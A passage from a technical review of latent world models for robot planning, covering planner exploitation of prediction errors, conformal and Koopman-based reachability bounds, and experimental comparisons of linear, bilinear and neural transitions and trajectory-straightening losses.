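The outer inequalities hold because no predicted cost is wrong by more than g. The middle one holds because the planner chose û over u\*. The chosen plan's cost therefore exceeds the best plan's by at most 2g.

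For example, suppose plan A truly costs 1.0 and plan B costs 1.9. If the model predicts 1.5 for A and 1.4 for B, then g = 0.5 and the planner chooses B. It loses 0.9, just under the limit of 1.0, because the model overestimated A's cost and underestimated B's. If the model had overestimated B's cost instead, the planner would still have chosen A.

A model can have no error on any recorded state and still have a large g, because the data do not constrain its predictions elsewhere. Searching over plans makes this worse. Suppose a planner minimizes an objective whose true value is 1 for each of 300 plans, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan it picks will have a predicted value of about 0.7. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes the same point about planners that minimize only the predicted distance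 to a goal, since that objective does not keep the actions or the predicted states close to the data.

You et al. tested the theory with small image-based world models on TwoRoom and Push-T. They trained each model on either one-step or multi-step prediction, with three random seeds, and planned five steps ahead. On Push-T, the three one-step models had validation losses between 0.0089 and 0.0103 but success rates of 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. A score for rollout accuracy on the states the planner could reach had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success.

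Two tasks, two training methods and three seeds make only 12 runs, so both correlations are rough estimates. The models' losses were also very similar, which makes a low correlation more likely. The result shows that validation loss is a poor way to choose between good models, but a model with ten times the loss would probably still plan worse. You et al. report that selecting models by the planner-reachable score did not work better than selecting them by measured success.

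Wang describes a more extreme case on FetchPush, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. A readout from the world model located the object to within about a centimeter after one predicted step. Yet planning succeeded in about 7% of episodes, roughly the share that started near the goal. Wang concludes that the planner was exploiting the model's errors outside the training data. Penalizing plans on which five separately trained models disagreed did not help. Vakalis cites earlier evidence that such penalties do not consistently track the model's true error.

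A planner can still choose a bad plan when the model's transition is linear. You et al. argue that a linear predictor creates no "holes", their term for bad plans that look good, because its predicted cost has a single minimum. But that minimum can be in the wrong place. In the two-action example from the previous section, an additive model predicted that pushing back would slow the robot, but it sped the robot up. In You et al.'s synthetic tests, the planner lost nothing when the true system was linear or when actions could not move the state away from the data. When neither condition held, the loss reached 11.9. Their theoretical bound for that case was 564, which is valid but too loose to set a useful horizon.

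Collecting more varied actions addresses the cause of these errors. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) reports that a planner trained on a narrow range of actions misjudged which states it could reach, and its plans ended far from their predicted endpoints. Widening the range nearly eliminated the error. An auditor should also measure errors on the planner's candidates by running a sample of them in a simulator and comparing their true and predicted costs. The sample may miss the worst error, so it gives an estimate of g but not a guarantee.

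### Reachable sets and conformal bounds

An auditor may want a region that contains the true outcome, rather than one predicted state and an error bar. A reachable set contains every state that a system can reach from a given set of starting states. Computing such sets takes much less work when the dynamics are linear. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) explains that bounding a neural model and its controller over T steps requires 2T nonlinear calculations. With linear latent dynamics and a linear controller, only the encoder and decoder require nonlinear calculations.

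The resulting set describes only the Koopman model, so Nath and colleagues enlarge it by a margin based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound new ones. They run the real system and the model together 100 times, rescale the errors to make them comparable across steps and state variables, and score each run by its largest error. The 96th smallest score sets the margin for 95% confidence, and the largest sets it for 99%. With fewer than 99 runs, the method gives no finite margin for 99% confidence.

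| Simulated system | State variables | Steps | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Hopper | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% | 11.0 s |
| Swimmer | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 21.4 s |

For the quadcopter, an earlier method without Koopman dynamics took 2,153 seconds and produced a larger set. However, the long horizons are closed-loop. A feedback controller compared the robot with a reference trajectory at every step and corrected deviations, which kept errors from accumulating freely.

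The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Under that assumption, the guarantee holds for any dynamics, including contacts. But 99% is an average over that distribution, so the failures could all occur in one rare and dangerous situation.

*Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (Naderi, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee without a failure probability. The method represents sets as zonotopes, each a center plus bounded multiples of fixed vectors. A linear transition maps one zonotope exactly to another. The method then enlarges each set to allow for noise, errors observed in the data, and the distance between a new state and the nearest recorded one.

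The guarantee requires a known limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the true next state can change as the current state and action vary. The data must also come within a known distance of every state and action that the system can reach. Naderi and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant and this distance from the same data, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. Impacts break the Lipschitz assumption because they make the dynamics discontinuous.

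The method was tested on two simulated systems with two variables each and on a small racing car with three state variables and two inputs. It produced tighter sets than the methods it was compared with, especially over long horizons. Covering more variables with samples quickly becomes impractical. At ten values per variable, the car's five variables require 100,000 samples, while the swimmer's 28 state variables alone would require 10²⁸.

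For most agents, conformal calibration is probably the more practical choice, but ordinary recordings are the wrong calibration data for a planner. The auditor should have the deployed planner choose plans from typical starting states, then run each plan without replanning and record the error in the quantity of interest at every step, so that the calibration set includes the errors the planner exploits. The horizon is the last step before the conformal margin exceeds the tolerance. It holds only for plans that this planner chooses with this model, so an update to either requires new runs. The procedure works just as well with a neural transition.

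## Measuring the accuracy given up for linearity

Conformal calibration works for any transition, so an auditor can get a horizon without linearity. A linear transition also lets a person break the rollout into separate parts. Estimates of its effect on accuracy range from a clear gain to complete failure, partly because most researchers changed other things along with the transition.

### A fair comparison

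A fair test of linear against nonlinear latent dynamics changes only the transition and keeps the encoder design, training data, losses, length of the training rollouts and number of parameters the same. Testing intermediate forms as well as the fully linear and fully nonlinear ones shows how much nonlinearity the task needs.

| Transition | Form | What an auditor can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | z' = Az + Bu | One list of eigenvalues and a separate contribution from each action |
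| Bilinear | z' = M(u)z | A list of eigenvalues for each action |
| State-dependent | z' = M(z, u)z | A log of the matrices used at each step |
| Neural | z' = f(z, u) | Jacobians around single states |

An encoder trained with a neural transition was not trained to produce coordinates that evolve linearly, so freezing it puts the linear model at a disadvantage. Retraining the encoder for each transition removes that disadvantage, but then the models differ in both encoder and transition. A developer can report results from both methods.

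The errors should be measured on decoded observations or in physical units because, as with the consistency loss, a model can lower its latent error by shrinking its latent states or by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. Dividing by the variance corrects only for the shrinking.

Task success should be measured separately because it can be almost unrelated to prediction error. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) compares 15 checkpoints of a model that predicts latent states on Push-T and reports a correlation of −0.010 between one-step error and planning success. The checkpoints' errors differed by only about 15%, so the result does not show that large errors are harmless. During the first epoch of training, before these checkpoints, the error fell by 32% and success rose by 4.4 percentage points.

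### Koopman Dreamer

Koopman Dreamer replaces the GRU in DreamerV3 with a mostly linear update of the deterministic part φ of the latent state:

φ' = clip(Kφ + Bu + H(φ, u) + Cs).

The terms do different jobs:

- **Kφ** is the rotation and scaling of coordinate pairs from the previous section. A pair with radius ρ and angle θ has the eigenvalues ρe<sup>±iθ</sup>, so one can read its decay and frequency directly.
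- **Bu** gives each action an effect that is the same in every state.
- **H(φ, u)** is the bilinear term. It projects the state and the action onto a smaller set of features, multiplies the two sets entry by entry, and maps the products back.
- **Cs** is the stochastic correction. A neural network reads φ and gives probabilities for 32 categorical variables, and s is a random sample from them. When an observation is available, a second network uses it to improve the sample.

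The clip function is a scaled hyperbolic tangent that keeps every coordinate within fixed limits.

Li and colleagues trained the model on nine simulated control tasks, with up to 500,000 environment steps per task. The inputs were joint angles and similar measurements, not images.

| Task | DreamerV3 | Koopman Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 131.7 | 292.3 |
| Cartpole | 856.0 | 873.3 |
| Cheetah | 596.3 | 692.8 |
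| Hopper Stand | 650.4 | 859.1 |
| Reacher | 961.8 | 979.0 |
| Reacher Hard | 948.6 | 987.0 |
| Walker Stand | 957.2 | 982.4 |
| Walker Walk | 881.0 | 942.3 |
| Walker Run | 655.5 | 572.0 |

Koopman Dreamer scored higher than DreamerV3 on eight tasks and lower on Walker Run. The DreamerV3 scores come from its own published benchmark, so differences in implementation and tuning could account for some of the gaps, especially the small ones.

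In 64-step rollouts under recorded actions, the mean squared error of the decoded observations was 23.2% lower than DreamerV3's, averaged over all steps and tasks. At the last step it was 12.7% lower. The average reward error was 5.6% higher. The latent error was 89.4% lower, a much larger reduction than in the decoded error, which shows that latent error can be misleading.

In the second test, a simulated drone with a laser range sensor had to reach a target among 120 cylindrical obstacles. Koopman Dreamer reached the target in 73.8% of 240 episodes and DreamerV3 in 53.8%. The 20-point gap is too large to be explained by chance differences between episodes. But Li and colleagues tested only one checkpoint of each model, and retraining the same model can change its success rate considerably, as it did for You et al. on Push-T.

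None of this isolates the effect of linearity. Koopman Dreamer also has training losses that DreamerV3 lacks, including one on the observations it decodes during rollouts without new observations, which is close to what the prediction test measures. To measure the accuracy given up for the linear core, one would have to train a GRU with the same extra losses.

### What the ablations show

The ablations are better controlled because each removes one component and keeps the other settings the same. Li and colleagues ran them for 80 episodes in one of the drone scenes, where the full model succeeded 71.2% of the time.

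| Version | Success | Collisions | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 71.2% | 15.0% | 163.8 |
| No limits on the radii | 72.5% | 16.2% | 130.3 |
| No slowly updated training targets | 68.8% | 28.7% | 143.2 |
| No bilinear term | 8.8% | 56.2% | 15.6 |

Forcing each action to have the same direct effect in every state loses by far the most accuracy. This version still had the neural correction and the clipping, so it was more flexible than a purely linear model. A velocity command moves the drone much the same way anywhere on the map, so its effect on the drone's own motion should be almost additive. But its effect on the range readings depends on the surroundings, because flying forward brings a tree closer only if there is one ahead. That may be why removing the bilinear term loses so much accuracy, though a version tuned without it from the start might lose less.

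Removing the limits on the radii hardly changed the success rate, but it increased the observation error at step 64 from 0.0160 to 0.0228, which is worse than DreamerV3's 0.0181. It also made the drone's actions about four times as variable.

Li and colleagues also trained six versions with different upper limits on the radii. The largest radius each version learned ranged from 0.849 to 1.026. The version at 0.849 had the lowest latent error at step 64 (0.0140), but it was not the best at predicting any observed quantity. A radius of 0.881 was best for the range readings and velocity, and 0.943 was best for the reward and the position relative to the target. Going from 0.943 to 1.026 raised the latent error from 0.052 to 2.27. Because clipping keeps the latent state bounded, the rollout drifts away from the correct path but does not grow to infinity.

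### What the eigenvalues explain

The drone model's radius of 0.881 gives its slowest mode a time constant of eight steps, or 0.8 seconds. This mode decays to 15% of its initial size over the 15-step rollouts used to train the policy, and to 0.03% over 64 steps. If a prediction 64 steps ahead still depends on where the drone started, that dependence comes almost entirely from the other terms.

The stochastic correction s is one way for information about the drone's surroundings to persist. During a rollout, the network computes s from φ, and s enters the next φ. The eigenvalues of K leave out this nonlinear feedback loop, as they do in S4WM, and describe only how the linear part would behave alone. An auditor who used them to measure the whole model's memory could wrongly conclude that it retains information about the surroundings for only a few seconds.

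An auditor could log the four terms at each step to see how much of every update is linear. They could also hold s at its average value, repeat the rollout and compare the decoded predictions. If the predictions barely change and clipping is slight, the model is close to bilinear and its matrices explain the prediction. If the predictions change a lot, the explanation has to include the network.

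### LEON

Some robot policies contain a world model that predicts image features, usually with a transformer. *LEON* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transformer in two such systems, VLA-JEPA and LaWAM, with a set of shared matrices and a small neural network. It starts from the bilinear approximation of a control-affine system, which leaves a projection residual. The small network learns that residual.

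LEON first maps the features of each image patch to a vector h. It then takes eight small steps of the form

h' = h + ⅛[A(ξ)h + b(h, ξ)], with A(ξ) = D + ξ₁B₁ + … + ξ<sub>M</sub>B<sub>M</sub>.

The matrix D is diagonal. D and the matrices B₁ to B<sub>M</sub> are the same for every patch and step. The network b adds the residual. Another network computes the coefficients ξ from h and the larger system's internal representation of the intended action. LEON is therefore state-dependent, and it never receives the physical motor command.

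On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, VLA-JEPA succeeded 99.0% of the time with LEON and 97.9% without it. LaWAM succeeded 98.8% of the time with LEON and 98.1% without it. On RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 two-armed tasks, adding LEON raised LaWAM's success rate from 92.6% to 93.3% in ordinary scenes and from 89.8% to 90.4% in randomized ones. Each RoboTwin score comes from 5,000 trials, few enough that chance alone could produce either gain.

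The ablations are more informative about linearity. Lu and colleagues trained every version of VLA-JEPA on the same LIBERO data and also tested each one on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, background and other conditions.

| Transition | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 97.40% | 79.54% |
| Residual feedforward network | 97.35% | 79.44% |
| Neural residual only, b(h, ξ) | 97.10% | 80.32% |
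| Fixed matrix plus neural residual | 97.50% | 79.93% |
| State-dependent matrix only, A(ξ)h | 98.25% | 81.41% |
| Full model without the learned map to h | 98.05% | 80.94% |
| Full model | 99.05% | 83.45% |

The state-dependent matrix beat the transformer even without the residual, so this amount of structure didn't visibly reduce performance. A fixed matrix was much less useful. Adding one to the neural residual raised the score by 0.4 points on LIBERO and lowered it by 0.4 on LIBERO-Plus. So most of the benefit came from letting a network choose the matrix, and an auditor can't interpret that choice. Nobody tested a fixed matrix alone, and the figures come from one set of evaluation trials per version.

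VLA-JEPA uses its prediction only as a training signal, so there is no rollout to log when the robot acts. LaWAM feeds the predicted features to the part that generates actions, so an auditor can inspect them for each decision.

LEON had its largest advantage on two small physical systems, where the models had similar numbers of parameters and Lu and colleagues averaged the results over five training runs. On a damped pendulum released with more energy than in training, LEON's angle error over eight seconds was 84.7% lower than the transformer's just outside the training range and 75.0% lower further out. On a driven oscillator with a stiffer spring than in training, LEON stayed more accurate for all 80 steps. Switching off the matrices at test time reduced accuracy on the oscillator more than switching off the residual did. Both systems are smooth and have no contacts, which suits a method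 derived from smooth equations.

### A humanoid on which the bilinear model loses

The most direct negative result comes from Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Koopman Structure Does Not Help Differentiable World Models*. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate 40 recorded human motions. The policy learned from gradients passed through 32-step rollouts of the world model. They replaced a feedforward world model (an MLP) with a bilinear Koopman model and left the rest of training unchanged.

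The Koopman model failed when it encoded the start state once and rolled out linearly. Its spectral radius was about 2, while the robot's real falling motion grows by only about 8% per step. Ge and colleagues limited the size of the matrix, which kept rollouts usable for 8 to 16 steps. After 4,000 training iterations, a policy trained on these linear rollouts still scored only 0.258, where 1 is perfect tracking. Converting the prediction back to a physical state and encoding it again at every step raised the score to 0.713.

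Re-encoding at every step loses most of what makes a linear model easy to interpret. Each step of the rollout passes through a neural encoder, so the rollout never reduces to powers of the matrix, and the matrix's eigenvalues no longer describe long-term behavior. The predicted change at any given state is still affine in the action (a constant plus a matrix times the action), which is useful.

The table shows the results after 12,000 iterations with encoding at every step, averaged over three training runs. The affine MLP is a neural network with the same restriction on actions but no Koopman coordinates.

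| World model | Return | Eight-step error |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.830 | 0.101 |
| Bilinear Koopman | 0.823 | 0.152 |
| Affine MLP | 0.821 | 0.165 |
| Koopman without the bilinear term | 0.783 | 0.311 |

Each run generated its own data, so the errors are not strictly comparable. On identical data, the Koopman model's one-step error was still 1.3 to 1.6 times the MLP's, although it had 52% more parameters. A smaller version with about as many parameters as the MLP did worse. The affine MLP had similar results, which shows that the extra error comes from the restriction on actions rather than from the Koopman coordinates.

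Ge and colleagues found that contacts did not explain the loss of accuracy. When they softened the ground contact, removed the torque limits, or did both, the error ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.57. The ratio was similar on three other simulated robots (1.47 to 1.55), but it was only 1.12 on HalfCheetah and 0.96 on Hopper, where the Koopman model lost no accuracy. Over eight steps, the Koopman model was more accurate than the MLP on both HalfCheetah and Hopper.

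They found that most of the extra error arises because the best affine model depends on which actions the policy takes. Suppose the true change in some quantity is u², and the recorded actions in one situation are all close to 1. The best affine model is then close to 2u − 1, which predicts 1.2 for u = 1.1, when the true value is 1.21. If the recorded actions are instead close to 2, the best model is close to 4u − 4, which predicts 0.4 for u = 1.1. An affine model therefore has to infer from the state which actions the policy is likely to take, whereas an MLP can use the action itself.

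On the humanoid, the state doesn't contain enough information to predict the policy's action, because the policy also sees its goal and earlier observations. When Ge and colleagues gave the models the policy's intended action as an extra input, the Koopman model's error ratio fell from 1.31 to 1.09. Linearizing the MLP around that action didn't reduce its accuracy, but linearizing it around the average action multiplied its error by 31.

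This matters for an audit because the fitted constant and matrix depend partly on the policy that collected the data. After a policy update, the same matrix may predict the wrong effects for actions that used to be rare. The effects were fairly accurate for actions close to the old policy's. The squared error of the matrix was 3% to 4% of its squared size for the Koopman model, compared with 2% for the MLP and 15% without the bilinear term. About 90% of the Koopman model's extra prediction error was in the constant, and much less was in the matrix, which an auditor would use to compare nearby actions.

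The loss in task performance was also small. The returns of the two main models overlapped across training runs, and the policy trained with the Koopman model performed better when the robot had both weaker motors and a heavier torso (0.541 versus 0.412). Only one fix brought the prediction error close to the MLP's. It put the action into the nonlinear encoder, which removes the affine structure.

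### Where linear models hold up

Linear models have done well on some tasks with contacts and images. *Koopman global linearization of contact dynamics for robot locomotion and manipulation* (2025) describes a linear model that lets a robot push or shove an object, making and breaking contact without a sequence fixed in advance. A bilinear model also predicted accurately, but planning with it took more than ten times as long. Planning speed is therefore a reason to use a linear model, in addition to readability.

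In *Going with the Flow* (2026), a robot learns dexterous manipulation from camera input. The version with linear dynamics had a higher average success rate over seven tasks than versions with nonlinear dynamics. The linear model predicts how a skilled behavior unfolds, not what happens under arbitrary actions, so it avoids the problem that occurred with the drone and the humanoid.

In the earlier sections' comparisons on robots with numerical inputs, a GRU narrowly beat the additive model of Mondal and colleagues on most datasets, and K-PWM lost accuracy when its bilinear transition was replaced with an additive one. None of this evidence tests a fixed linear transition on images of many interacting objects. The limits on state tracking give some reason to expect such a transition to do poorly there, particularly when objects swap places out of view.

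### Straighter trajectories as a softer constraint

A developer can also keep a neural transition and encourage the latent states to move in straight lines. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, took the displacements between consecutive latent states, v<sub>t</sub> = z<sub>t+1</sub> − z<sub>t</sub>, and added the loss

1 − cos(v<sub>t</sub>, v<sub>t+1</sub>),

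which is zero when the path does not turn.

A latent path can follow linear dynamics without being straight. A frictionless mass on a spring is exactly linear, but its latent state moves in a circle. If the phase advances by 60 degrees per step, successive displacements also differ by 60 degrees, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. The loss penalizes this oscillation even though a linear model describes it perfectly. A straight path at constant speed has eigenvalues of 1, which contain no information about physical rates.

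The purpose is easier planning. Wang and colleagues analyze the case z' = Az + Bu, where the planner minimizes the squared distance to a goal after K steps. The condition number is the ratio of the cost's steepest curvature to its shallowest, and a large one slows gradient descent. If A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε, and B is square and invertible, the condition number is at most

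κ(B)²((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))<sup>2(K−1)</sup>,

where κ(B) is the condition number of B. With κ(B) = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2.2 for 5 steps and 122 for 25.

The theorem assumes a linear transition, but the experiments used a transformer. The table shows success rates for a gradient-based planner with one of the encoders, first without and then with the straightening loss.

| Task | One plan, no replanning | Replanning at every step |
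|---|---|---|
| Wall | 80.0% → 90.7% | 90.7% → 100% |
| U-shaped maze | 44.0% → 94.0% | 81.3% → 100% |
| Medium maze | 72.0% → 82.7% | 96.7% → 98.7% |
| Push-T | 70.0% → 77.3% | 78.7% → 85.3% |

The benefit on Push-T was less reliable in other settings. With an encoder that summarized each image in a single vector, success under replanning fell from 11.3% to 8.7%. With the encoder in the table and a goal 50 steps away instead of 25, it fell from 26.7% to 24.0%. Both changes are within the variation between test sets.

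*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a case in which the straightest model was the worst planner. The paper compares LeWorldModel with two models trained to recover the action from consecutive latent states, one of which also had to recover the measured physical state. The straightness score is the average cosine on the cube task, and the last column counts the directions that contain 95% of the latent movement.

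| Model | Straightness | Success | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 74% | 17 |
| Action recovery | 0.62 | 85% | 30.2 |
| Action and state recovery | 0.55 | 87% | 32.8 |

Liu and colleagues explain how a high score can be misleading. If the latent state can move along only one line, successive displacements point in either the same direction or opposite directions. The average score can then stay high despite a few sudden reversals, because most steps continue in the same direction. LeWorldModel's trajectories showed this pattern, with long straight stretches and occasional near-reversals.

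The comparison does not show that straightness caused the lower success, since the models had different training losses and LeWorldModel's success rate came from its original paper. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie et al., 2026) found the opposite association. Its variant of LeWorldModel had straighter trajectories on both tasks, and success rose from 84.7% to 89.0% on Push-T and from 67.3% to 76.3% on the cube task. The variant's latent states also varied in fewer directions than LeWorldModel's, so a low dimension is not always harmful either.

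In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, Fu and Ning (2026) ran a more direct test by adding the straightening loss to LeWorldModel itself. They used several planners. The sampling planner in the table tries 128 action sequences at a time and refines the best ones.

| Task | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 89.3% → 86.7% | 85.3% → 82.7% |
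| Cube | 63.3% → 73.3% | 59.3% → 65.3% |
| TwoRoom | 76.7% → 97.3% | 41.3% → 65.3% |
| Reacher | 83.3% → 81.3% | 76.7% → 81.3% |

Straightening helped on the cube and TwoRoom tasks but made little consistent difference on the other two, where the changes were within the variation between repeated evaluations. Fu and Ning then replaced straightening with a loss that makes the angles between latent displacements match the angles between the actions that caused them. This raised success on Push-T to 92.0% with the sampling planner and 89.3% with the gradient planner, but success on Reacher still fell by 2.7 points with the sampling planner. On Push-T, the action alone almost completely determines how the agent moves in one step (R² of 0.999). On Reacher, the action alone explains none of the fingertip's movement, but the action and the arm's current state together explain 98%.
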